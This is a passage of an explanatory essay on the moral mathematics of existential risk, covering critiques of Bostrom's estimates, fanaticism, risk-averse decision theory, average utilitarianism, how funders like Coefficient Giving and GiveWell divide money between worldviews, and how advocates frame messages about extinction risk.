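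These arguments show that a large drop in risk is possible, but none of them shows that the risk would fall to one in ten million per century and stay there. The arguments from wisdom and wealth give little reason to expect a fall that large.

### Other corrections to the arithmetic

Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) examines Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives, which relies on a 10⁻⁸ change in the chance that humanity survives for the whole billion years. If the risk is constant, even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long requires it to be below about 1.8 in a million per century. (The paper gives 1.6, but its formula gives 1.8.) Many longtermists think the risk is now 15–20%, so Bostrom's seemingly tiny change could require later generations to make the world about 100,000 times safer, which people today cannot make them do.

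Bostrom's arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the condition that risk must fall after this century. The extra chance of lasting a billion years is the reduction in this century's risk multiplied by the chance that humanity lasts that long if it survives this century. If the second number is 1%, cutting this century's risk by one in a million produces Bostrom's 10⁻⁸, but the second number is practically zero if risk stays high.

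Another mistake is to consider one danger and ignore the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to make a biological catastrophe 1% less likely. They assumed humanity would otherwise number ten billion for a million years. On their highest estimate of the danger, 2% per century, each year of life saved costs about 13 cents. When Thorstad adds other dangers that bring the total risk to 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If the spending reduces the danger only in this century, the cost is $250.

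He compares this with roughly $100 per year of life for the best global health charities. On these figures, biosecurity goes from about 800 times as cost-effective as those charities to less than half as cost-effective. Even then, it would be a bargain for governments that pay tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life. But with lower estimates of the biological danger, the cost per year of life can reach tens of thousands of dollars or more.

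By the same calculation, if one danger has probability b and the total risk is r, cutting that danger by a fraction f this century is worth fbv/r. Evidence that pandemics are more dangerous therefore strengthens the case for working on them, while evidence that other risks are greater weakens it. Thorstad (2026) can therefore consistently argue, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, that doubts about an AI takeover make other causes relatively more attractive.

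His third correction is to the number of future people. Bostrom counts how many people the Earth could support, whereas demographers ask how many children people are likely to have. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. That is about three times the number now alive, and raising the birth rate might then matter more than preventing extinction.

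Thorstad makes a similar change to the philosopher Christian Tarsney's model of space settlement. In Tarsney's model, settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and spending $1 million on preventing extinction does more good than spending it on global health if the later risk is below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad assumes that settlers would fill each planet before moving on, which slows them to about five light-years every thousand years and lowers the threshold to about 0.145% per century.

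These figures are good reasons not to treat the largest possible population as the expected one. But the fertility projection assumes that current behaviour will continue for many centuries. A population eventually dwindles if women have slightly fewer than two children on average and can keep growing if they have slightly more, so a modest change in how many children people want could overturn the result. Thorstad also notes that digital minds designed to multiply might come much closer to filling the available space.

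### A small chance that the stakes are enormous

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell accepts that risk might stay high, but thinks relying on that would be overconfident. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, he recommends dividing one's confidence between models in which risk stays constant and models in which it eventually falls. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, he argues that even 99% confidence in a low-stakes model makes surprisingly little difference to the expected value.

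Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century and a 1% chance that it drops to one in ten million after this century. The expected gain from a 10% cut in this century's risk is

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 200,000 ≈ 2,000 centuries

Nearly all of this comes from the model that is probably false. But the result depends on how far the risk might fall. With a 1% chance of a drop to 0.1%, the expected gain is only about 0.3 centuries. An expected gain of one century would require about 4.5% confidence in a drop to 0.1%, about 0.45% confidence in a drop to 0.01%, or about a 1 in 220,000 confidence in a drop to one in ten million.

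Uncertainty about the annual risk of extinction matters even if the risk itself never changes. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01% a year, humanity can expect to last 1,000 years in one case and 10,000 in the other. The average is 5,500 years, the same as with a known risk of about 0.018% a year. The lower estimate dominates the average because most of the expected future lies in the cases where humanity survives.

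The fall in risk need not be sudden either. A commenter on Chappell's post notes that the future remains enormously valuable if the risk in the Nth century falls in proportion to 1/N. For example, the risk could be 20% this century, 10% in the next and 0.2% in the hundredth. Humanity would then have about a 3% chance of lasting a billion years, and a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth over 10,000 centuries. Most of that value would disappear if the risk stopped falling at 0.1%.

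Thorstad answers that Chappell's method lets people choose a probability without giving evidence for it. Anyone can invent a hypothesis with enormous stakes, such as a future dictator named Carol who tortures everyone for a very long time. Nobody would give that a 1% chance just because it is possible. The strong version of the time of perils hypothesis combines several claims: risk is very high now, will drop within a few centuries, will drop by a factor of 10,000 or more, and will stay low for millions of years. Thorstad does not think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

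He also objects to giving the same reply to every criticism. Suppose a longtermist gives each of three claims at least a 1% chance: that risk will drop lastingly, that the population will be huge if it does, and that her moral theory is right. At 1% each, the chances multiply to one in a million, which would reduce an expected gain of 200,000 centuries to 0.2.

Chappell says this misreads him. He was explaining how expected value works and used 1% as an illustration. He objected to Thorstad calling the arguments for a time of perils "inconclusive", as though that were enough to defeat longtermism. He also considers a lasting drop in risk far more credible than a dictator named Carol. This seems right, because most people want to avoid dying in a disaster and will keep working to prevent one.

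Chappell is right that a lasting drop in risk cannot be ignored just because it is unlikely. But that does not establish how unlikely it is. The two writers disagree about whether the burden of proof falls on the person who proposes a probability such as 1% or on the person who thinks it should be negligible. More evidence about whether a technologically advanced society could remain safe for millions of years would help more than settling who bears that burden.

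### Fanaticism

Someone who always maximises expected value, with no limit on how good an outcome can be, will give up any certain good for any chance, however tiny, of a large enough one. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow and use magic to give you a vast number of happy years. However unlikely you think this is, he can raise the number until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. One defence, which Chappell is inclined to accept, is to believe him less as he promises more, with your confidence falling fast enough to cancel the larger reward.

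Knowing the probabilities does not solve the problem. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. She can exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then exchange that for a hundred years at 99.9% of the previous probability, and so on. Each exchange seems sensible because it multiplies the reward by ten and hardly changes the odds. But after 50,000 exchanges, her chance of winning is less than one in 10²¹, and she will almost certainly die that night.

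Avoiding this outcome means giving up something that seems obvious. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" carries over from one step to the next, the last ticket must be better than the first. She could refuse one of the exchanges, but she would then be turning down a vastly larger reward to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or she could say that each ticket is better than the one before although the last is worse than the first. She would then find it hard to choose sensibly among several options, since whichever she picked, another might be better.

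Besides putting a ceiling on value, one can refuse an exchange by ignoring very small probabilities. The philosopher Bradley Monton suggests ignoring those below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, but whether a chance counts can then depend on whether one considers people's actions separately or together. If each of a million donors has a separate 10⁻²⁰ chance of preventing a catastrophe, each chance is below the threshold, but their combined chance of about 10⁻¹⁴ is above it.

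Much work on existential risk does not involve probabilities this small. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Cyclists sensibly wear helmets on a 35-mile ride to guard against a smaller risk, a chance of dying of about one in a million. If humanity also has a 1% chance of a very long future after avoiding the catastrophe, the spending has a one-in-ten-million chance of securing that future. A donor who gives $1,000 of the total has a chance of about one in ten trillion, still well above Monton's threshold.

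The 1-in-100,000 figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Thorstad points out that adding more doubtful assumptions can push the probability below even a very low threshold. Bostrom's calculation with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ clearly depends on fanaticism. A government that can reduce its citizens' risk of death by 1 in 1,800 at a reasonable cost does not need to decide whether fanaticism is right.

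### When caution favours extinction

Expected value also ignores attitudes to risk. Many people would take 30 extra years of good life for certain over a 50% chance of 100 years, even though the gamble's expected value is 50 years. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits this choice by giving more weight to worse outcomes. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew applies it to longtermism and finds that even mild caution can make human extinction preferable to survival.

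As a simplified example, suppose a long happy future is worth 1, extinction 0 and a long miserable future −1. The happy future has a probability of 0.1%, the miserable one 0.001%, and extinction the rest. The expected value is 0.00099, so humanity's existence is good in expectation.

One cautious rule squares the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. The 50% chance of 100 years then counts as 0.5² × 100 = 25, which is less than 30. The happy future has a weight of 0.001², or one in a million. The chance of avoiding misery is 0.99999. Squared, this is about 0.99998, so the miserable future has a weight of about 20 in a million. Misery now counts twenty times as much as happiness, and certain extinction would be better than leaving things as they are. Making both long futures more likely in the same proportion would be worse still.

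The example depends on the happy future being very unlikely. If its probability is 50% and the miserable future is still a hundred times less likely, the same rule gives the happy future a weight of 25% and the miserable one about 1%, so survival is clearly good. This kind of caution therefore threatens maxipok mainly for people who think humanity will probably not last long anyway. Like a focus on suffering, it also gives them a reason to work on preventing the worst futures first.

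Chappell objects that if you asked ordinary people whether to destroy the world to avoid a one-in-ten-million risk of a terrible future, they would think you were insane. This is a serious problem if the theory's main attraction is that it fits people's attitudes to risk. Pettigrew replies that maximizing expected value also has consequences most people would reject, such as letting a million people die to raise the chance of a billion-year future by 1 in 10¹⁴. Chappell also doubts that a long miserable future is as likely as one in 100,000, partly because people could end their own lives. Pettigrew answers that people often go on living when their lives are not worth living.

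Pettigrew goes further and argues that even someone who doesn't mind risk should respect the attitudes of the people a decision affects, as the leader of a climbing party should turn back if the others would find the route too dangerous. One critic replies that a utilitarian has no reason to do this, just as she has no reason to accept a friend's moral views before deciding whom to save. Pettigrew thinks attitudes to risk are more like preferences than beliefs, so nobody can dismiss them as mistaken. But most of the people affected by extinction do not exist yet, and nobody knows how much risk they would accept.

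### If goodness does not add up

All these calculations assume that a future with twice as many equally happy people is twice as good. Average utilitarianism denies this. It measures how good the world is by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, so the number of future people seems to matter much less. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) shows that this conclusion changes once we count the people and animals our choices don't affect.

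In one example, ten billion people live now with a well-being of 1, and avoiding a catastrophe would add 10¹⁷ future people with a well-being of 2. The alternative is to raise present people's well-being to 1.5. If nobody else has ever existed, avoiding the catastrophe raises average well-being from 1 to almost 2, and helping present people raises it to 1.5. Avoiding the catastrophe is therefore only about twice as valuable as helping present people.

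The world also contains past animals and perhaps distant civilisations. If their average well-being is close to zero, including them dilutes the benefit to present people and greatly changes the comparison.

| Others who exist whatever we do | Value of avoiding catastrophe, relative to helping present people |
|---|---|
| None | About 2 times |
| 10¹³ | About 4,000 times |
| 10²⁰ | About 40 million times |

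The middle figure is a cautious estimate for past mammals that gives each animal less weight for its shorter life and smaller brain. The last figure would be right if the universe held a thousand other civilisations as large as ours might become. Average utilitarianism then almost agrees with a theory that adds up how far each person's well-being is above the average of these others. If that average is zero, this theory is the same as total utilitarianism.

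Someone might count only those whom present actions could still affect, which would exclude ancient animals and most aliens. Tarsney and Thomas reply that people should want to make the whole world better. They add that most choices hardly change how many wild animals will live over the next century, or how well they will live, so those animals can still dilute the average.

Average utilitarianism can also count our survival as bad. If the universe is full of aliens who are happier than future humans would be, adding more humans lowers average happiness. Nobody has evidence about how happy distant aliens are, so an average utilitarian cannot be confident whether our survival is good.

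Tarsney and Thomas compare a catastrophe with no catastrophe, and leave for later work how such theories should treat a small change in the *risk* of one. If average utilitarians maximised the expected average, the table would also apply to changes in probability. With 10¹³ others, cutting the risk by one percentage point would then be worth about 40 times as much as the improvement for present people. But Tarsney and Thomas think people who reject adding up well-being may also have good reasons to reject this way of handling risk, and no alternative is generally accepted.

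## Dividing money and effort between existential risk and other causes

The share of a budget that a donor should spend on reducing existential risk depends not only on how much a reduction is worth, but also on how much risk her money would remove and how quickly the results would shrink as she and other donors spent more.

### Why the biggest problem may not need the next dollar

A donor needs to know the marginal value of a dollar, meaning what one more dollar would achieve. This differs from the total value of solving a problem, which is what the world would gain if the problem went away. Extinction by asteroid would be as great a loss as extinction by virus, but astronomers have already tracked most of the large asteroids near the Earth, so another million dollars will probably do more good in biosecurity.

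80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, ranks problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness. One can write the three as factors of marginal value:

good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The last factor measures neglectedness, which matters because a dollar increases a small field's funding by a larger percentage than a large field's. According to 80,000 Hours, work on engineered pandemics gets $1–2 billion a year, and climate change gets about 500 times as much. An extra $10 million would therefore increase spending on pandemics by 0.5–1% and on climate change by at most 0.002%. If the two problems were equally tractable, climate change would have to be about 500 times as large a problem for the money to do as much good there.

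Neglect is not enough by itself. Nobody spends anything on preventing a collapse of the physical vacuum, because nobody could prevent one.

### A budget of $100 million

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to divide between existential risk and a near-term cause such as child health, and nobody else funds either. Returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of spending on a cause does the same amount of good. A doubling for existential risk does 1,000 times as much good as a doubling for child health. If x and y are the two amounts in millions of dollars, the trustees should maximise

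1,000 ln x + ln y, where x + y = 100

If the trustees give x dollars to existential risk and y dollars to child health, the next dollar does good in proportion to 1,000/x in the first cause and 1/y in the second. The best budget makes these equal, since otherwise the trustees could do more good by moving a dollar from one cause to the other. So x is 1,000 times y, which means existential risk gets 99.9% of the money and child health gets about $100,000.

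Now suppose the trustees are unsure about the weights. They are equally confident in a long-term outlook, with weights of 1,000 to 1, and a near-term outlook on which only child health counts. Before choosing any projects, they could divide the money in proportion to their credence, or degree of confidence, in each outlook. They would allocate $50 million to each, and existential risk would get half the budget.

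They could also keep a single scale and average the weights. Existential risk would then have a weight of 500 and child health a weight of 1, so existential risk would still get 99.8%. The table shows its share at other levels of confidence.

| Credence in the long-term outlook | Share on a single scale | Share if credence divides the budget first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 50% |
| 10% | 99% | 10% |
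| 1% | 91% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% |

The single scale is the right procedure if the weights are right. Moving from 99.9% on existential risk to an even split halves spending on existential risk and doubles spending on child health about nine times. With weights of 1,000 to 1, the loss from that one halving is over 100 times as large as the gain from the nine doublings. But a mistake about the weights could waste almost the whole budget, and child health would get almost nothing even if the trustees thought the long-term outlook was probably false.

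Dividing by credence makes sense if the two outlooks have no common scale, or if fairness requires giving each some of the money. It keeps the trustees from betting everything on one outlook, but the split doesn't reflect how much is at stake, so existential risk would get half whether its weight was 10 or 10 million.

Money from other donors can change the answer under either procedure. Suppose other donors already spend $20 billion on existential risk and $10 million on child health. The next dollar is worth 1,000/20,000 = 0.05 if it goes to existential risk and 1/10 = 0.1 if it goes to child health. So even on the single scale with weights of 1,000 to 1, the trustees should give child health about $10 million before they give anything to existential risk.

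### Scoring, bargaining and splitting

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, describes someone torn between a theory of justice, on which she should put right injustices in her community, and a theory of welfare, on which she should reduce existential risk. The best-known proposal for such cases is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for an option. To do this, she scores each option on each theory, multiplies each score by her credence in that theory, and adds up the results for each option.

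In Baker's example, an agent could lie to avoid a trivial awkwardness. She has a credence of one third in Kant's ethics, on which honesty scores 10 and lying −100, and two thirds in utilitarianism, on which honesty scores 1 and lying 2. Honesty therefore has an expected score of 4 and lying −32, so she should tell the truth, even though she thinks it more likely that she ought to lie.

This method produces the single-scale column in the table above. It needs a common scale for theories that disagree about what matters, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that one exists. It also leads to fanaticism, because a theory with high enough stakes can determine the choice even when we give it very low credence. A ceiling on the scores would help only if every theory had one. As Baker points out, total utilitarianism has none, and someone who is really uncertain about morality can't give it zero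 credence.

Another remedy is to rescale the theories so that higher stakes alone don't give a theory larger scores. If each outlook's weights in the budget example were made to add up to 1, the averages would be almost equal and existential risk would get about half. Baker rejects rescaling because it makes the method insensitive to stakes, and in this example it does bring back the even split and its main fault.

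Bostrom and Ord have proposed a moral parliament. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and she does what the delegates would agree on. To stop a 51% majority from deciding everything, Bostrom has the delegates bargain as if each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. If they are bargaining only over money, two equal blocs will probably split it evenly.

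Bargaining helps more when some projects serve both sides. If two vaccine projects would save the same number of children, and one would also help against an extinction-level pandemic, the near-term delegates can agree to fund that one in return for a concession elsewhere. A fixed split could miss this deal. The parliament's weakness is that nobody knows exactly what its imaginary delegates would agree to, which depends on the voting rules and on what happens if they fail to agree.

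Coefficient Giving, a large funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, uses worldview diversification to divide its money. It gives mainly on behalf of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews, which are sets of contestable beliefs about values, evidence and how change happens. They favour, respectively, global health and wellbeing, preventing global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and helping animals as well as people. The funder doubts that a common scale exists, so it generally divides money by how credible it finds each worldview. It accepts that it will therefore "fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

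### Karnofsky's reasons for diversifying

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organisation, set out the approach in *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky 2016), starting with the case against it. The Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against cages could improve a year of a hen's life for about a cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, and none if hens don't matter. The two would be about equally good only within a narrow range of weights on hens' lives, so one worldview is probably far better than the others, and a funder that doesn't mind risk should perhaps bet on its best guess.

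His reply depends on diminishing returns. He guesses that, at his funder's scale, spending ten times as much on a cause like farm animal welfare or AI risk would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a grant of a given size does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 in each of the others. Giving ten such grants to the best would do 2 × 5 = 10 units, while giving one to each would do 5 + 9 = 14.

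Spreading the money loses its advantage if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others, since the two approaches do equal good at exactly nine times (2 × 9 = 9 + 9). At 1,000 times as good, concentrating the money would do 2,000 units of good and spreading it 1,009. Karnofsky accepts that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. A defender of diversification therefore needs a separate reason to doubt that the best worldview is 1,000 times as good.

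Karnofsky argues that calculations about the far future rely on numbers with very little support. Some people argue that the far future should come first even if the arguments for it have a 99% chance of being wrong, because so much is at stake if they are right. Karnofsky objects that this leaves them no realistic way to change their minds. He is uncertain about both the inputs to expected-value models and the method itself, and he sees that some thoughtful people know the arguments for each worldview and still reject it. All things considered, he puts the main worldviews "in the same ballpark".

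This is a judgement, and Karnofsky admits he finds it hard to model. Someone who trusts expected value will reply that doubts about a calculation should reduce its result, which could still leave existential risk far ahead. But Karnofsky is right that if a method gives the same answer at 99% doubt as at 50%, there is almost no point in thinking further about that doubt.

His other reason is fairness. If people with different values had to agree on how to use money before knowing which of them would be rich, they might decide that a very rich person should fund everyone's favourite cause up to the point of diminishing returns. Karnofsky estimates that the rich person's own cause would lose at most half of what it could have achieved, and the other causes would gain far more. A longtermist could ask why future people are left out of this negotiation. Karnofsky would have to answer that the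 parties represent value systems, and that longtermism is already one of them.

In a later essay, *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Holden Karnofsky warns that anyone who maximises one thing will sacrifice everything else for it, which is a terrible idea unless they are sure it is the right thing. Effective altruists disagree even about whether a larger future population would be good. A commenter answered that most social pressures already push people towards moderation, so the greater danger may be forgetting why maximising matters.

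Karnofsky doesn't think small donors should diversify, whether they give $100 or $100,000 a year. In a field that already gets $1 billion, another $100,000 lowers the value of the next dollar by about 0.01%, so whichever cause was best before the gift will almost certainly be best after it.

### One named risk or better institutions

A donor who gives everything to reducing existential risk must still choose between targeted work on one danger, such as stockpiling masks against a pandemic, and broad work on institutions, education or economic growth. Bostrom pointed out that maxipok is neutral between them.

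Broad work can reduce many risks at once. Ord estimates the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, and the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. On those estimates, a reform that cut every risk by 1% of its size, by making governments better at handling danger, would lower total risk as much as a programme that cut the pandemic risk by 5%. The reform would also help against dangers nobody has thought of yet. Beckstead adds that the worse people are at predicting something, the less their plans should depend on specific predictions about it.

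It is hard to know whether a reform would achieve even that 1%. *Longtermist institutional reform report*, from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, blames political short-termism on what officials know, what they want, and what their institutions reward. Its recommendations include commissioners or parliamentary committees to represent future generations. Institutions can last, as Iceland's parliament has since 930. But Founders Pledge is unsure how much these causes matter, how much short-termism harms the long-term future, and how far reform would change policy. If each of three steps had a 20% chance of working as hoped, the whole plan would have less than a 1% chance.

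Targeted plans can have as many doubtful steps as broad ones, but a donor can often check the early steps. Some targeted plans are also broader than they sound. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity plan includes protective equipment, safer buildings and detection systems that work for any pathogen, so nobody has to predict which one will appear.

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours took improving institutional decision-making off its list of pressing problems, along with global priorities research and building the effective altruism movement. Its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) explains that these are ways of solving other problems, which makes them hard to rank against the problems themselves. The organization still considers them very important, so the change is not evidence that broad work has failed.

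### What funders and advisers do

Coefficient Giving spends heavily on both existential risk and near-term causes. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025. The amounts in the table come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) and its announcement of new money for GiveWell, which recommends health charities with strong evidence behind them.

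| Area | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and security | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| People and farm animals | Over $400 million | $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations alone |

In 2025, the funder gave roughly two-fifths of its money to catastrophic risks and roughly two-fifths to near-term causes. Its spending on both has grown quickly since then. It is spending more on AI because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because organisations need time to grow before an expected wave of new donors arrives. In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

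Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives two reasons for the health spending. If much more money is coming, it is better to spend some now, while saving a life is still cheap, than to leave good projects waiting. AI could also make the world so rich that fewer people need this kind of help later. The funder therefore lowered its bar for health grants from a year of healthy life for every $50 to one for every $100. On GiveWell's scale, the new bar is about 4.5, while GiveWell's own is 6. Because a dollar at GiveWell's bar does about a third more good, the funder moved money to GiveWell's recommendations to bring the two bars closer. It calls the increase a one-off and concedes in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that the expected donors may never appear.

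In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, and that people had a chance to influence it before laws and norms were in place. Its staff also lacked the time to cover AI properly alongside everything else. It keeps its older advice online and still lists some other jobs, but it does little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It acknowledges that this leaves those areas more neglected and that the new strategy may not work.

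The ranking doesn't depend entirely on concern for future generations. 80,000 Hours says that if it cared only about people alive today but still expected AGI by 2030, AI and pandemics would plausibly stay at the top. Global health might come first if it gave up its views on AGI, future generations and animals, as well as its openness to uncertain projects.

GiveWell has kept to near-term causes. Its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants in 2025 and projects close to $1 billion or more in 2026. More than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, mostly from preventable causes. GiveWell sets its cost-effectiveness bar at a level where it expects to be able to fund everything above it. As more money came in, it lowered the bar from 8 times its benchmark to 6, which may add about $90 million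 in grants in 2026. About $50 million of its 2026 grants fill gaps left by cuts in foreign aid.

### Which rule fits the practice

A funder that weighted existential-risk reduction 1,000 to 1 over global health on a single scale would buy almost no malaria nets. Yet Coefficient Giving's largest grant ever is for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It is paying $212 million of the $276 million grant, more than the $160 million of its largest AI safety grant. If returns were logarithmic and nobody else funded either area, Coefficient Giving's 2025 division of money between the two would be best only if they had about equal weight.

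A funder that cared only about existential risk could save money it couldn't yet use until it had more staff, so spending that money on nets makes sense only if the lives they save count for something in themselves. The nets may get only money that AI safety can't use, because grantmakers' time is scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes millions of dollars that "just sit in an account for another year" when a post stays empty. Dalva, in *Eric Dalva’s quick takes*, called the increase for GiveWell a bad decision, though a comment in the same discussion says the objection is much weaker if the money doesn't come at the expense of other causes. Berger also says the organisation still faces some decisions in which one worldview's gain is another's loss.

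A fixed split by credence in each worldview doesn't fit well either. GiveWell reported that, before the increase, Coefficient Giving expected its recommendations to make up a little over 10% of the funder's giving in 2026. The new commitment is close to half of the $2 billion the funder was on track to give this year, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), though the actual share may be lower because the funder's announced commitments add up to more than $2 billion. The share rose this much within months because the funder expected more money, and it reported no new confidence in the near-term worldview.

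Coefficient Giving seems to combine two methods. Within global health, it compares grants on one scale and moves money between them until the next dollar would do about as much good in any of them. To divide money between worldviews, it relies mostly on judgement, although Berger writes that it sometimes tries to equalise returns across causes too. He also told Smith that the organisation doesn't spend more on American democracy because that cause is less neglected than others.

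80,000 Hours comes closest to using a single scale that weights existential risk heavily. In 2016 it rated AI risk over a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, according to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. With logarithmic returns, a lead that large would disappear only if spending on AI risk grew a thousandfold while health spending stayed the same. But a small team, like a small donor, has reason to specialise even without such a lead. 80,000 Hours doesn't want everyone to work on its top problems, partly because someone might achieve 100 times as much in a job that suits her better. It also says its list would have to be totally different if everyone followed its advice.

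## Choosing what to advocate and how to argue for it

Donors can pay for masks and malaria nets, but only governments can pass laws or sign treaties, so much of the work on existential risk is persuasion. An advocate who follows maxipok should ask for whatever would lower existential risk the most, and argue for it with the reasons most likely to succeed.

### Scoring a message

A message lowers the risk only if it reaches people, changes what they believe, and leads some of them to do something that improves policy. It can also provoke opposition. Its expected effect is roughly

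N × (b × a × d − o × e)

N is the number of people a campaign reaches, b is the share of them it persuades, and a is the share of those persuaded who then act. The average action lowers existential risk by d. A share o of the audience acts against the campaign, and each of them raises the risk by e.

Suppose a group wants stricter laws on AI and can send only one message. It can warn that AI might kill everyone, or it can talk about fraud and harm to children. The numbers in the table are invented, and each point stands for a one-in-a-trillion reduction in existential risk. A message about fraud is worth fewer points because a law against fraud would do less to prevent extinction.

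| | Extinction message | Present-harms message |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1 million | 1 million |
| Share persuaded | 4% | 10% |
| Share of those who write to a legislator | 5% | 5% |
| Letters | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Value of each letter | 10 points | 2 points |
| Total before any backlash | 20,000 points | 10,000 points |

Now suppose only the extinction message causes a backlash, and each hostile letter cancels one supportive letter. If 0.05% of the audience write hostile letters, the extinction message scores 15,000 points and is still the better choice. At 0.1% the two messages score the same. At 0.15% the extinction message scores only 5,000, and above 0.2% it does more harm than good.

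The group could hardly find out in advance which of these cases it was in. In a trial with 2,000 people, it should expect one hostile letter if the true rate is 0.05% and three if it is 0.15%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the two messages would reduce existential risk equally, maxipok gives no reason to prefer either, although the present-harms message would also protect children from harm now. Anyone who values that protection for its own sake would choose that message.

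### Moving concern instead of adding to it

If advocates make people afraid of existential risk, governments could exploit that fear to justify aggression or repression. In a note to his 2013 warning about this, Bostrom suggests that advocates might avoid the problem by keeping the total amount of concern roughly constant and giving existential risk a larger share. He imagines that people have a fixed number of "fear tokens", so that as they came to worry more about existential risk, they would worry less about smaller risks, such as a terrorist attack or natural disaster that kills a few thousand people.

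The idea makes sense if governments gain power mainly because the public is more frightened overall. But what people fear also matters. Someone who fears earthquakes wants stronger buildings, while someone who fears that any biologist could make a virus that kills everyone may want the state to watch every biologist. Moving fear from earthquakes to viruses could therefore increase support for surveillance even if the total amount of fear stayed the same. Bostrom says that some future dangers might require states to monitor every significant group or individual, and that it would be hard to keep such states from becoming oppressive. An advocate who takes this warning seriously should consider the powers she is asking for as well as the fear she is causing.

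The proposal could also harm the people who face the smaller risks. If voters care less about earthquakes, more people may die in them. Experiments are needed to test whether people have a fixed amount of concern to divide among risks.

### Future generations or people alive now

Advocates disagree about whether to mention the far future. Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, argues that they usually shouldn't with non-philosophers. Many of the dangers could arrive within decades, so someone under about 50 has a selfish reason to worry about them. It is inefficient to start by asking her to care as much about people in the year 30,000 as about herself. If she hears instead that she and everyone she knows might die, her first objection will probably be that this is unlikely, which is the point most worth discussing. Appealing to near-term danger also avoids the charge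 that advocates lack sympathy for people suffering today.

Alexander admits that the two ways of arguing can lead to different choices. Suppose someone can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or prevent a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only people alive now, while a longtermist strongly prefers to prevent the war. But he thinks such choices rarely come up. Using a population of seven billion, he equates a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction with saving 7,000 lives, which he says would cost about $30 million through the best health charities. He expects that spending $30 million on existential risk could reduce it by much more than one in a million.

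Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, goes further in *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”* (2022). He says that most of what effective altruists do about these risks is justified if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime and biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. Both claims will sound strange to most people, and every further claim about moral philosophy gives listeners something else to disagree with. Nanda is sceptical of total utilitarianism and cares more about people alive now than about distant generations, but he doesn't think this makes any important difference to what he should do.

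One reader replied that a large danger isn't enough, because people also need a plan that would reduce it, and careless work on AI or biology could increase it. A campaigner against factory farming could also agree that extinction risk is important and neglected, but say the same of factory farming. Nanda accepts that a person could reasonably believe both his claims and still think global poverty or farm animals a bigger problem. His short argument may persuade someone to take extinction risk seriously, but it doesn't establish that reducing it should come first.

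In a comment replying to Alexander, MacAskill said he would promote both ideas and see which catches on, but he leans towards talking about future generations, partly because early message tests found the two about equally appealing. His main reason is that advocates should promote their goals rather than the means they currently favour. People who hear that eating less meat is good for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which does not help chickens. Environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s left behind a movement hostile to one of the best sources of clean energy.

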